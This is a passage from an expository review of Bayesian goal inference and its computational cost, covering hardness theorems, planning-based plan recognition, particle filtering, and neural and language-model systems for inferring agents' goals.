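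Keeping B low isn't enough if there are many observations, because Dagum and Luby proved that estimating the posterior is then NP-hard for any B above 1. Many weak clues can together constrain the goals as tightly as a few decisive ones. Suppose a sampler keeps every simulated set of goals and weights it by the probability of the actions the woman took. Each action can change the ratio between two weights by a factor of B, so after twenty actions with B at 2.7, one sample can count nearly half a billion times as much as another. A thousand samples are then of little use if they miss the few sets of goals that hold most of the posterior probability.

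The table gives the main results from Kwisthout's overview for estimating a posterior probability to within ε. Each "no" assumes that randomised algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems efficiently.

| What stays within fixed limits | Is there an efficient sampling method? |
|---|---|
| The error ε | No |
| ε, the number of observations and the number of arrows into each variable | No |
| B | No |
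| ε and how improbable the observations are | Yes |
| ε, the number of observations and B | Yes |

Exact inference depends on treewidth and the number of goals, neither of which appears in the table. If there are only a few possible goals, an observer can watch for as long as she likes and still calculate exactly. If there are many, she can still use sampling, as long as she has seen only a few unsurprising actions. Sampling would tell her roughly how likely the woman is to want tea, but it wouldn't usually find the most probable of a billion combinations, because each may be far too rare to appear in a thousand samples.

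A long scene involving an agent with many goals gets no guarantee from either approach.

### Which inputs does the mind handle?

Researchers often find that sampling algorithms run fast and give good answers. Some have proposed that people do something similar, and Vul and colleagues argued in 2009 that a few samples can be enough for a good decision. Kwisthout and colleagues accept that the algorithms often work. Their explanation is that a Bayesian model usually covers every possible input, while the algorithm does well only on some. They therefore ask modellers to state which inputs those are and to restrict the model to them.

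Chater and Oaksford, two leading proponents of Bayesian models, have gone further and argued that intractability isn't a problem for these models. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) quote them in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*. On their view, a Bayesian model explains why a behaviour succeeds, and the person only has to behave as if she had done the calculation. Similarly, a bird can fly without knowing any aerodynamics, even though we need aerodynamics to explain its flight.

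Van Rooij and colleagues consider five things that "as if" might mean here:

- **The brain gets the answer by some physical process that isn't computation.** There is no evidence that any physical system can solve NP-hard problems efficiently. People have claimed this of soap bubbles and folding proteins, but the claims haven't held up.
- **The brain does the calculation unconsciously.** This makes no difference to how many steps it takes.
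- **Evolution or learning has worked out the answers in advance.** People understand endless new situations, and nothing could have stored an answer for each of them.
- **The brain uses a heuristic with no limit on its errors.** If the Bayesian model is intractable, any fast heuristic will disagree with it on infinitely many inputs. For those inputs, people's behaviour can support the model or the heuristic, but not both.
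- **The brain uses an approximation with limited errors.** This is where the hardness theorems apply, so the modeller has to show that the particular model is an exception.

They prefer another reading of the comparison with birds. No bird can fly in every storm, and a good explanation of flight covers the conditions in which birds do fly. Likewise, people may behave as if they were using the general Bayesian model because its answers match what they compute in normal situations. Outside those situations, we should expect people to make mistakes.

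In *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Kwisthout and van Rooij argue that anyone who claims that approximation makes a model tractable should define the kind of approximation they mean. If that approximation is intractable in general, they should also name the features of a situation that would make it tractable, prove that those features are enough, and provide evidence that everyday situations have them.

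They illustrate this with a method that we can apply to the woman's unknown beliefs. The observer picks a set of beliefs at random and finds the most probable goals for someone with those beliefs, rather than summing over everything the woman might believe. The observer repeats this a few times and takes the majority answer. The method is efficient if the network has low treewidth, the variables have few values, and the most probable goals rarely depend on the beliefs. For example, if two randomly chosen sets of beliefs lead to different goals only 10% of the time, three samples will give the right majority about 99% of the time. Finding the majority answer exactly remains intractable under the same conditions, so efficiency here requires the approximation as well as the restrictions.

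There is less evidence that those conditions hold. Kwisthout and van Rooij suggest that human learning may favour low treewidth, as machine learning does to keep a network from fitting noise in its data. They know of no study confirming that unobserved facts usually make so little difference to the best explanation. The method also weights every set of beliefs equally, however far-fetched, so its answer can differ from the most probable goals.

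The demand for a proof may be too strict. Engineers reasonably rely on SAT solvers for enormous formulas without a proof of which formulas are easy. But anyone can quickly check a SAT solver's solution by putting the values into the formula. There is no equally quick way to check that a combination of goals is the most probable one, or that a posterior of 0.76 is close to the true value. A sampler that has missed the right goals entirely may give the wrong ones a high probability without any sign of error. So someone who relies on such a method without a proof needs another way to measure its errors, such as comparing its answers with exact ones on small cases, and then has to hope that large cases behave the same way.

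Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes?*, asks what it could mean for the mind to approximate Bayesian inference by carrying out a different computation. He considers three interpretations and finds problems with each. He thinks these problems weaken one of the main reasons for adopting the Bayesian approach, as well as its practice of starting from an ideal solution and working down to the mechanism. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, had already argued that these models can't show that people are rational by Bayesian standards, because the models rely on approximations. He rejects the reply that people are approximately rational by those standards, and the proposal to change the standard of rationality.

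The breakfast example shows why the question is hard to settle from behaviour. The exact posterior for cereal was 0.76. Suppose each of many observers draws three samples from this posterior and reports the fraction that are cereal. About 44% of them will be certain she wants cereal, about 1% will be certain she wants tea, and the rest will report one third or two thirds. Their average answer will be very close to 0.76, even though none of them will report that number. Baker and colleagues compared inverse planning with their volunteers' average ratings, and we would expect a good match with an average whether each person had computed the posterior or only taken a few samples from it.

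## How do planning-based algorithms make goal inference affordable?

Exact goal inference takes a lot of computation because the observer has to solve the agent's planning problem for every combination of goals. Early planning-based algorithms reduced the computation needed to solve each planning problem, and a more recent one is also designed to avoid considering every goal.

### Asking a planner twice

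A planner is a program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. Planning is intractable in general, but planners, like SAT solvers, often do well in practice. A planner searches outward from the current situation and uses a rough estimate of the distance to the goal to choose where to look next. With a good estimate, it can reach the goal after visiting a tiny fraction of the states that dynamic programming would have to visit.

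In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) used planners to infer goals. A goal explains the observed actions if they could be part of a lowest-cost plan for it. To test a goal, the planner finds the lowest cost of achieving it, first with any plan and then with a plan that contains the observed actions in the right order, possibly with others in between. If the second cost is higher, the observer rejects the goal.

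In their example, six lettered blocks stand in a tower that reads S, T, A, R, E, Y from top to bottom. A builder will rearrange them to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees three of his actions: he takes T off A, takes R off E, and later picks T up from the table. The first two don't narrow down the word, because all three words require them. But "year" has no T, and in "yeast" the T belongs at the bottom, where he could have left it after putting it down. Picking it up again would lengthen either plan. Only "tray" requires him to pick T up again, because T goes on top last, so the observer can infer that he is spelling "tray".

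This test rejects a goal as soon as the agent makes one unnecessary move. A year later Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced it with a probability. For each goal, the planner now finds the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then

P(actions | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

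Like the choice rule, the formula is based on the idea that a plan's probability falls exponentially with its cost. Bayes' rule then combines these probabilities with the prior as before. So that an ordinary planner can do both searches, Ramírez and Geffner add a fact to the problem that becomes true only once the agent has performed the observed actions in order. They then ask the planner for one plan that reaches the goal with this fact true and another that reaches it with the fact false.

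For example, a walker crosses a grid towards one of six places. Each step along a row or column has length 1, and each diagonal step has length √2. After six steps, the shortest route to place A that includes those steps has length 11.24, and the shortest that doesn't has length 8.07, so Δ is 3.17. For place C, Δ is only 0.83. With β at 1, the formula gives the walker's path a probability of 0.04 if he is heading for A and 0.30 if he is heading for C. If the two places were equally probable beforehand, C is now about 7.5 times as probable as A. The earlier test would have rejected all six places, because the walker's full path isn't a shortest route to any of them.

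The formula considers only the best plan of each kind. Suppose four plans reach a goal at the same lowest cost, and only one contains the observed actions. The agent should then perform those actions a quarter of the time, but Δ is 0, so the formula gives one half. Ramírez and Geffner consider this approximation reasonable when lower-cost plans are much more probable than higher-cost ones and the best plans are unique or differ in cost. In a kitchen, though, plans often have equal costs because many steps can be done in any order.

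The method calls a planner twice for each candidate goal, so 20 goals take 40 calls, and its accuracy depends on the quality of the plans. In one set of puzzles, someone arranges six blocks to spell one of 20 words. A planner that guarantees the shortest plan took between 20 and 35 minutes per puzzle, and the true word was always among those ranked most likely. A greedy planner, which stops at the first plan it finds, took less than a minute. But the true word was among the top-ranked only 54% of the time when the observer had seen half of the builder's actions, and 73% when the observer had seen all of them. The method subtracts one plan's length from another's, so if one of the two plans is two actions too long, Δ is wrong by two, which changes the odds by a factor of 7.4 when β is 1. Greedy planning did much better on other problems. For example, it always found the true goal of a simulated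 hacker among 15 candidates, in about five seconds.

The method assumes that the outcome of every action is certain and that the observer knows the starting situation. *Temporally extended goal recognition in fully observable non-deterministic domain models* (Pereira, Fuggitti and colleagues, 2023) extends it to actions with uncertain outcomes and to goals that include an order, such as visiting one place before another. Two other difficulties matter more for watching people. To keep up with the agent, the observer has to call the planner again for every goal after each new action. And if the agent has made a mistake that puts a goal out of reach, the observer can't compute the cost of a plan for that goal, because no such plan exists.

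### Simulating an agent who plans as she goes

People usually think a few steps ahead, act, and think again, rather than working out a whole plan before they start. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) builds this habit into its model of the agent. The simulated agent searches a limited number of states, which varies at random and averages 38 in most of the paper's tests. It then heads for a promising state it has found and searches again when it gets there, or earlier if something unexpected happens. The search is also slightly random, so the agent sometimes overlooks a good route, but once it has a plan, it follows it.

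The observer uses this model in an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It is a particle filter, which keeps a limited set of weighted hypotheses, or particles, and updates them as observations arrive. Each particle here consists of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. If the agent could want any of three gems, the observer might start with ten particles for each gem.

When the agent acts, the observer checks whether each particle's plan covers the current moment. Most do, so she runs the planner only for the few whose plans have run out. This avoids most of the computation, because she never plans further ahead than the simulated agent would. She then multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the new observation if that particle were right. The model allows for a little noise in the observations, but a particle that puts the agent one square away from the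 agent's actual position still loses a factor of about 3,000 in weight.

After a while a few particles hold nearly all the weight. The observer then resamples, copying the heavy particles and dropping the light ones. She can also "rejuvenate" the set by trying out a goal near the agent's current position, or a new plan from the point where an old one went wrong. Each change must pass a standard acceptance rule, which keeps the changes from distorting the posterior.

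In one maze, each key opens one door and then disappears. The agent wants the blue gem, one of three in the maze, which is behind two doors, but she has only one key. She ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze and uses hers on the first door, after which she can never reach the gem. Sequential Inverse Plan Search still identifies the blue gem as her goal, because it allows for agents who plan only a few steps ahead and might easily make this mistake. A method adapted from Ramírez and Geffner's goes back to giving all three gems the same probability, because no plan can still reach any of them.

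Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared their algorithm with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes the value of every action under each goal in advance and then applies the choice rule, much as Baker and colleagues did in their maze experiments. When there were too many states to update them all, this method updated a random sample. A second version was given the states the agent would visit, which no real observer could know in advance. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the agent's path, and the average time per step.

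| Task | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | The same, knowing the states in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals, 125 states) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors and keys (3 goals, about 10⁵ states) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Spelling with blocks (5 goals, about 10⁵ states) | 91%, 4 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2 s |
| Computer intrusion (20 goals, about 10³⁰ states) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

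With 125 states, the older method is faster and more accurate. In the doors and intrusion tasks, it learned nothing from its sample of states and did no better than guessing. The programs ran on different computers and in different languages, so the running times are only a rough guide, but the number of states visited shows a similar gap. In the doors task, Sequential Inverse Plan Search visited about 2,100 states, and the older method visited about 250,000.

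When the agent took optimal paths, Sequential Inverse Plan Search ranked the true goal first in between 67% and 100% of cases. The method adapted from Ramírez and Geffner did so in every case at the same stage, but took up to 30 times as long to run. The remaining test paths came from the same simulated agent that the new algorithm assumes, which made the test easier. The algorithm was therefore also tested on paths by five people, where it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time with doors and keys and 73% with blocks.

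In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal on ten paths, six of which included detours or failures. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of Sequential Inverse Plan Search and at 0.51 with those of the stronger version of the competing method. The difference was clear when an agent turned back to fetch a key it had passed. People quickly changed their minds about its goal, but the posterior under the choice rule changed more slowly because each step back could be just another slip.

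### Why a cost of G × B × T doesn't contradict NP-hardness

A later version of this agent makes the cost easy to state. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, let the agent do at most B steps of search each time she acts, to improve her estimates of how far each action would leave her from the goal. She then chooses an action by the usual rule. This search involves no randomness, so the observer can simulate it exactly. For T actions and G possible goals, her total work is proportional to

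G × B × T

With 500 goals, a budget of 100 search steps and 12 actions, the total is 600,000 search steps, and doubling any of the three numbers only doubles it.

This is consistent with the proof that goal inference is NP-hard, because the proof measures the size of a problem by the number of goal variables, while G counts their combinations. Twenty yes/no goals give 1,048,576 combinations, which would take over 1.2 billion search steps with the same budget and number of actions. Each additional goal doubles this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge the point and cite Blokpoel and colleagues. The formula is polynomial in G because the list of goals is already exponentially long, which is also why Kwisthout's one very large goal had a fast solution.

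The factor B accounts for the computation that planning requires, and it is small only because the observer assumes that the agent plans with little computation. This assumption is defensible for human agents because people can't solve intractable planning problems either. Whatever a person did to choose her actions must have been feasible, and an observer with similar abilities can imitate it.

However, the agent had to plan for only one goal, and she may have had much longer to do it than the observer has. A chess player may spend half an hour on a sacrifice that gains an advantage ten moves later. To an observer who simulates 100 steps of search, it may look like a blunder or an attempt to lose. Commuters likewise follow routes they worked out years ago. With a limited search budget, the observer infers which goals would explain the actions if the agent planned quickly, rather than if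 she planned well. This is easier, but the answer is useful only if she did plan quickly. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' tests, larger budgets generally made the inferences more accurate.

### Thinking of the goal in the first place

Even a few hundred goals are too many to simulate one by one in real time. Someone who watches a friend fill a kettle thinks of tea, and perhaps coffee, because these usually go with boiling water, and doesn't consider everything else a person could want. Similarly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' open-ended version of Sequential Inverse Plan Search proposes goals that often go with what the agent has already achieved, then uses inverse planning to discard those that don't fit the agent's actions.

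The method was tested on Block Words, a game in which a builder stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer tries to guess the word. The proposed guesses come from a simple statistical model of which letters tend to occur together in English. The program usually proposes a word by completing the tower that the builder has just added to. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, the program tests the possibility that the builder moved the last block to reach one underneath.

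Suppose the builder puts "i" on top of "n" and "k". The program proposes "pink", among other words. It simulates someone spelling "pink" from the beginning of the game and finds that the actions so far fit well, so it gives "pink" a high weight. Next the builder puts "t" on top of "p". A program that only completes words would still propose "pink", because the letters "ink" are still there. But someone who wanted "pink" would now have to lift "t" off "p" and put it elsewhere, which takes two more actions than putting "t" on the table in the first place.

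With β set to 1, as in the paper, someone spelling "pink" would choose the table over the "p" by odds of 7.4 to 1. If those are the only two options, the probability of choosing the "p" is 0.12. Someone who wanted "drink" and only needed the "t" out of the way would have no reason to prefer either, so the probability would be 0.5. Choosing the "p" therefore makes "pink" about four times less probable relative to "drink", and the next resampling may eliminate "pink".

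The program also divides each new goal's initial weight by the probability of proposing it. The program proposes common words more often, and they already have a higher prior, so without this correction their popularity would count twice. When the program adds a goal late, it has to evaluate that goal against everything the agent has done since the start. The work can therefore grow with T² instead of T, though reusing earlier calculations keeps it close to T in practice.

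### The Block Words experiment

A hundred people in the United States played the game, each in 8 of 16 scenarios. The word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 candidates. At each pause in the animation, players could add or remove guesses. Each correct answer earned a bonus of 10 cents divided by the number of guesses listed, so every extra guess reduced the bonus.

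The researchers compared the players' guesses with three models: the hybrid just described, exact inverse planning over every candidate, and the proposals alone. They measured similarity by dividing the overlap between two distributions by their combined extent, which gives 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no word in common. The hybrid scored between 0.33 and 0.36 depending on the number of particles, exact inverse planning scored 0.31, and the proposals alone scored between 0.30 and 0.32. Two randomly chosen halves of the players scored 0.44 when compared with each other.

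These gaps are small, and the researchers tuned the models to fit the same players. They also excluded 175 of the 800 responses, in which players never changed their guesses or never removed any. The evidence is better in the scenarios designed like the "pink" example, where an obvious completion of the word stops making sense. The players and the hybrid were both considerably more accurate in these scenarios than the proposals alone, which suggests that people do check whether a goal fits the builder's actions. The players also differed from one another about as much as separate runs of the hybrid with two particles did. Exact inference can't explain these differences because it always gives the same answer.

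People and the hybrid also make some of the same mistakes. In one scenario, the builder's first moves suggest the wrong words, and halfway through, the players and the hybrid with two particles still gave a lot of weight to "atom" and "custom". In another, the word is "chump", but the builder's moves make "jump" and "hump" seem likely. Most players didn't think of "chump" until the last step, and the hybrid with two particles didn't produce it until then either. Exact inference gave it a noticeable probability two actions earlier, even though it is a rare word with a low prior.

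Evidence can raise the probability of a goal with a low prior, but only if that goal has been proposed. If each proposal has a 1% chance of being "chump", making two proposals after each of 12 actions gives only a 21% chance that it comes up at all. More particles help, and with larger numbers the hybrid tends to avoid the misleading words that people stick to. The researchers suggest that people may look for new explanations only occasionally. They also hope to use language models to propose goals in less artificial situations.

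People seem to take shortcuts when reasoning about plans as well as goals. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, showed 47 people an agent collecting parts to build an item. Each part had several copies, so the agent could take many routes to the same item. Full inverse planning, which sums over all the routes, correlated at 0.77 with people's ratings. A model that gives more weight to plans that are easy to predict from the agent's path so far correlated at 0.92. Full inverse planning did worse when the agent had more kinds of part left to collect, and so more routes to choose from. Nakahashi and Yamada designed the nine tasks to make the two models disagree, so the results are useful for comparing the models but provide little evidence of how often people depart from full inverse planning in daily life.

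### Working backwards from a single scene

Sometimes the observer arrives too late to see any actions. If she walks into a kitchen and finds a man standing by an open cupboard, she has to imagine both how he got there and where he is going next. The probability of the scene under each goal is then a sum over every starting point and every route that includes that scene.

Lopez-Brau and colleagues estimated this sum by rejection sampling, keeping only the simulated routes that passed through the observed position. Even on a 7-by-7 grid, this took more than 300,000 simulated routes per goal. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports comparable results with 10 simulated routes.

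Chandra and colleagues adapted a technique from computer graphics. To draw a three-dimensional scene, a program has to calculate how much light reaches the camera. Few of the rays that leave a lamp get there, so the program avoids wasted work by tracing rays backwards from the camera until they meet a lamp. Similarly, the researchers start from the agent's observed position. They simulate the agent's path forwards to the goal and backwards into the past, one step at a time, so every simulated route passes through that position.

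At each backward step, the program favours positions from which an agent with this goal would probably have moved to the current one, and adjusts the route's weight to compensate. Because a route could extend back forever, the program stops with a fixed probability after each step, and gives longer routes more weight to make up for those that ended early. Finally, it divides each route's contribution by its length, because an agent on a long route spends a smaller share of it at any one spot.

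In a larger maze, for example, the agent stands next to a green key, and the program infers that he wants the blue gem behind the green door. The model's inferences correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people across three kinds of task. Chandra and colleagues measured accuracy by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With 10 samples per goal, the average distance from their own method's 1,000-sample answer was about 0.03 to 0.05 on the small grid and 0.11 to 0.16 in the maze with keys.

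In a task with half-finished words, however, the error was 0.36. On average, the method's probability for some set of words was wrong by that much, which is a large error for anyone who has to act on the answer. Rejection sampling did far worse, at 0.985, because it usually had to discard all 10 samples. In the maze with keys, the new method's results were between 0.31 and 0.41 away from those of rejection sampling with 10,000 samples. Some of that distance may be noise in the rejection sampler, but the saving in samples doesn't mean that ten are always enough. The method also has to repeat its work for every candidate goal.

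### Which guarantees the methods carry

The table lists what theory guarantees for each method if its model of the agent is correct.

| Method | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Ramírez and Geffner, with an optimal planner | Exact costs for the best plans | A bound on the error from ignoring all other plans |
| Ramírez and Geffner, with a greedy planner | Nothing about the probabilities | Correct costs |
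| Sequential Inverse Plan Search | The answer approaches the exact posterior as the number of particles grows | A useful error bound with ten particles per goal |
| The open-ended version | The same, if the proposals can produce every goal | A useful error bound with few particles, or that the true goal comes up at all |
| Chandra and colleagues | An unbiased estimate of the scene's probability under each goal | A known rate of convergence, which they leave to future work |

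An estimate is unbiased if it would be correct on average over many runs. Unbiased estimates can still mislead an observer, because she usually has only one run and because the posterior she computes from them can be biased. Suppose a scene has a probability of 0.1 under each of two equally probable goals, so the correct posterior for each goal is 0.5. For the first goal, the program always returns 0.1. For the second, it finds a rare route in one run out of three and returns 0.3, and otherwise it returns 0. Both estimates are unbiased, but the posterior for the second goal is 0.75 in a third of the runs and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.25 instead of 0.5.

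More samples shrink this error, but nobody has shown how many a given scene needs. For goals made up of many yes/no parts, Dagum and Luby's theorem makes it unlikely that a modest number of samples can guarantee a useful error bound for every problem.

In the Block Words experiment, the hybrid had not converged even with 50 particles. With two particles, the probability it gave the true word had a standard deviation of 0.22 between runs, larger than the average probability itself. With 50 particles, the standard deviation fell to 0.05, and each action took about one second to process, compared with seven for exact inference. But the hybrid then gave the true word an average probability of 0.178, while exact inference with the same planner gave it 0.153. These averages would agree if the hybrid had converged, so its posterior still favoured the words it proposed most readily. This bias happened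 to help in these 16 scenarios, and we know about it only because exact inference over at most 807 words was still feasible.

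## Can trained networks and language models replace the calculation?

Sequential Inverse Plan Search starts planning only once the agent has begun to act, and it starts again for every new agent. With amortised inference, an observer who expects to watch thousands of people in the same kitchen could do most of the computation beforehand. Training a neural network takes a lot of computation, but it is done only once, and the trained network then answers each query almost instantly.

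The breakfast example shows why a trained network can approximate the posterior. A computer simulates 10,000 mornings. For each one, it draws a goal from the prior, draws the woman's actions from the planning model, and stores the two together. She goes to the fridge first on about 4,100 mornings and wants tea on 46% of those, which matches the posterior from Bayes' rule. The network takes the actions as input and outputs a probability for each goal. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true goal. For the mornings when she goes to the fridge first, the average penalty is lowest when the network gives tea a probability of 0.46. With enough simulations, a flexible enough network and successful training, the outputs would therefore match the posterior for every sequence of actions.

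Unlike rejection sampling, amortised inference uses every simulated morning, because each may resemble one the observer will see later. But there are so many long sequences of actions that most never come up in training, so the network has to generalise from similar ones that did.

Even unlimited training wouldn't remove the difficulty in general. A trained network is a circuit of fixed size, and computer scientists believe that no circuits of polynomial size can solve NP-hard problems on every input, however long they take to design. (This conjecture is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.) In the example of the thief and the electrician, an estimate off by less than one half would solve a satisfiability problem. If the conjecture is right, a network of practical size can't give even roughly correct estimates in every such case.

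Recent systems differ in which part of the calculation they give to a trained model.

### A network that predicts the destination

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a network on simulated pedestrians. The simulated map has 24 destinations, including places to eat, study and exercise. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that up to five of the places are closed. He picks an activity, then a place for it that he thinks is open, and takes close to the shortest route there.

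The network's input is ten earlier walks by a pedestrian, five of his recent walks, and the beginning of his current walk. It first estimates his preferences and which places he believes are open, then predicts his destination from those estimates and the current path. The training set contained 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians, and the simulator supplied the correct preferences, beliefs and destinations.

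The researchers compared the network with inverse planning. Inverse planning used a prior based on how often the pedestrian had visited each place, and it gave each step a probability proportional to exp(−β × remaining distance). The table shows how often each method ranked the true destination first. A random guess would be right about 4% of the time.

| Test walks | Share of the walk seen | Network | Inverse planning |
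|---|---|---|---|
| Same pedestrians as in training | Half | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| Same pedestrians as in training | All | 55.6% | 93.1% |
| New pedestrians, new combinations of false beliefs | Half | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| New pedestrians, new combinations of false beliefs | All | 55.9% | 94.2% |

Halfway through the walk, the two methods are about equally good, and the network does no worse with new pedestrians. Oddly, the network still gets the destination wrong nearly half the time when it is given the complete walk, which includes the destination. It does slightly better when the last tenth of the walk is missing. Doering and colleagues explain that the network averages over all the steps of the path, which dilutes the last one. Inverse planning had an advantage here because its rule for steps closely matches the way the simulator produces routes, while the network had to learn that rule from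 examples and learned it only partly.

The network learned even less about beliefs. Its estimates of beliefs are explicit, so the researchers could edit them. For walks to one of the pedestrian's three favourite places, they changed the estimate to indicate that he believed his destination was closed. Nobody in the simulator walks to a place he believes is closed, so the probability the network gave that destination should have dropped to zero. Halfway through the walk, it fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. A version of the network with no estimate of beliefs predicted destinations about equally well.

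It is also unclear whether the intermediate estimates make the predictions more accurate. In the main tests, the network usually beat a control that had the same training but could bypass the estimates. However, in a repeat of the comparison with five training runs each, the control was right 25.3% of the time and the network 19.6%.

This design does the hard search while generating the training data. Recordings of real people don't come with labels for their beliefs, so someone has to simulate thousands of agents whose goals and beliefs are known. The simulator must already contain a good model of how people choose.

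### A language model that writes the rules

An engineer usually writes the planning model for each new situation by hand. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write it in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*. In one of their scenarios, Alice is on an obstacle course with a gold and a silver trophy behind a green door and a bronze one behind a red door. She picks up a red key. On this course, a key opens any door of a different colour, so she probably wants gold or silver. If keys opened doors of their own colour, she would probably want bronze. The language model translates the description of the scenario into code, which inverse planning then uses to infer Alice's likely goal.

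A later system, LIRAS, also handles pictures. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, used a small language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write code specifying which objects exist, what each action does, and which goals, beliefs and costs the agent might have. The same model reads the pictures one grid square at a time. If the resulting code doesn't run, the model writes it again. An extended version of Sequential Inverse Plan Search then computes the posterior.

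To test LIRAS on unfamiliar rules, the researchers showed the same 16 mazes with different instructions about the keys. Twenty people for each set of rules judged which gem the player wanted. The table gives each method's correlation with people's average judgements. In the third column, the language model still wrote out the rules but then estimated the probabilities itself. The last column compares the judgements of one half of the people with those of the other half.

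| Rule for the keys | LIRAS | LIRAS without the Bayesian engine | OpenAI's o3 | Half the people against the other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key opens one door of its colour | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Each door needs two keys | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Keys are reusable | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| A key opens a door of another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The small language model could write usable rules, but it was poor at reasoning from them. On two older tasks, about food trucks and an astronaut's route, its correlations with human judgement ranged from −0.08 to 0.20 without the engine and from 0.75 to 0.87 with it.

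OpenAI's o3, a much larger reasoning model, did about as well as LIRAS except when keys were reusable. In one maze, the player walks up and then turns right, towards a blue key. If each key works only once, a player who wanted gem A, C or D would have taken a closer blue key on the left, so people and LIRAS favoured B. If keys are reusable, the key on the right opens both blue doors on the way to A, and people and LIRAS rated A and B about equally likely. But o3 did the reverse, rating A and B about equally likely with single-use keys and favouring B with reusable ones.

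With only 16 mazes, even the gap for reusable keys is within the margin of error. Newer language models may well do better than o3. The scores also measure agreement with people rather than how often the player wanted the favoured gem, so a system that shared people's mistakes would score well.

LIRAS leaves much of the search to the language model, which decides which rules, goals and beliefs to consider. A mistake at that stage adds no uncertainty to the posterior, because LIRAS writes only one model for each scene. If the language model writes that keys break after one use when they don't, the engine will infer the player's goal under the wrong rules. The instructions also listed every available action, so the tests don't show whether LIRAS can work out unstated rules. Ying and colleagues point out that people often work out such rules from common sense.

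### A language model that rates the actions

A language model can also replace the planner, which normally supplies the probability of each action under each goal. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) ask a language model for this probability directly. For example, the model estimates how likely a man is to walk to the cabinet if he wants wine and believes it is in there. Bayes' rule then combines these estimates for all his actions.

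Large language models know a lot about households but aren't trained for this task, and training them is expensive. So the researchers trained a small model on simulated apartments and used the change in its answers to adjust the large one:

P(action) ∝ P_large(action) × P_small, trained(action) / P_small, untrained(action)

If training doubled the probability the small model gives an action, the formula doubles the weight the large model gives it.

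The system correctly answered 81.3% of the 600 questions in MMToM-QA, which are about 134 videos of people looking for things in a simulated apartment. The best earlier system scored 76.7%, and people scored 93.0%. Without the adjustment, the same large model scored 69.4%.

The system was nearly as accurate in five settings not used in training, scoring between 79.7% and 80.5% in places such as a medieval castle and outer space. These settings were probably no harder than the apartment, since a large model with no adjustment scored 66.6% in the apartment and between 68.3% and 70.2% elsewhere. The results suggest that the training carries over to new objects and places, but they are weaker evidence that it carries over to agents who plan in an unfamiliar way.

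Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the adjusted model's probabilities can be from those of a large model trained directly on the task, assuming that the small model's changes approximate a step of that training. The bound doesn't limit the distance from the correct posterior. In their tests, a directly trained 70-billion-parameter model scored 71.9% and the adjusted version scored 79.4%, so being close to the directly trained model would not be very reassuring.

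Small errors in the probabilities can also build up, because Bayes' rule multiplies them. The average video shows about 36 actions, so if the language model favoured the wrong goal by an extra 20% at every action, the combined error would favour that goal by about 700 to 1.

### People as short programs

Someone who sees a pedestrian waiting at a red light can predict, without knowing where he is going, that he will cross when it turns green. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that much everyday behaviour follows scripts like this one. Its system, ROTE, shows a language model the agent's recent actions and has it write up to 30 short Python programs that might have produced them. ROTE then weights each program using Bayes' rule. It treats the programs as almost deterministic, so each gives its predicted action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among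 the other actions.

Suppose an agent with six possible actions is moving right along the top wall of a grid. One program has it patrol the walls clockwise, and another has it go back and forth between left and right. They make the same predictions until the agent reaches the corner, where the first predicts a move down and the second a move left. If the agent moves down and ε is 0.1, that move has a probability of 0.9 under the first program and 0.02 under the second, so this single step multiplies the odds in favor of the first program by 45.

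Once ROTE's programs exist, running them takes very little time. ROTE is slower than asking a language model directly if the observer wants only the next step, but much faster if she wants a long series of predictions.

In one test, agents followed ten handwritten scripts on a small grid. ROTE correctly predicted 52% of their actions over several steps, compared with at best 34% for asking a language model directly and 20% for an earlier system that combines a language model with inverse planning. When people acted out the same scripts, ROTE's accuracy was at most 33%, and the other two methods did about as well as guessing randomly among the six actions.

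Jha and colleagues describe ROTE's predictions as human-level, partly because they found no statistically significant difference between its accuracy and people's. But a small study can easily miss a real difference, and people were clearly better at predicting some purposeful behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

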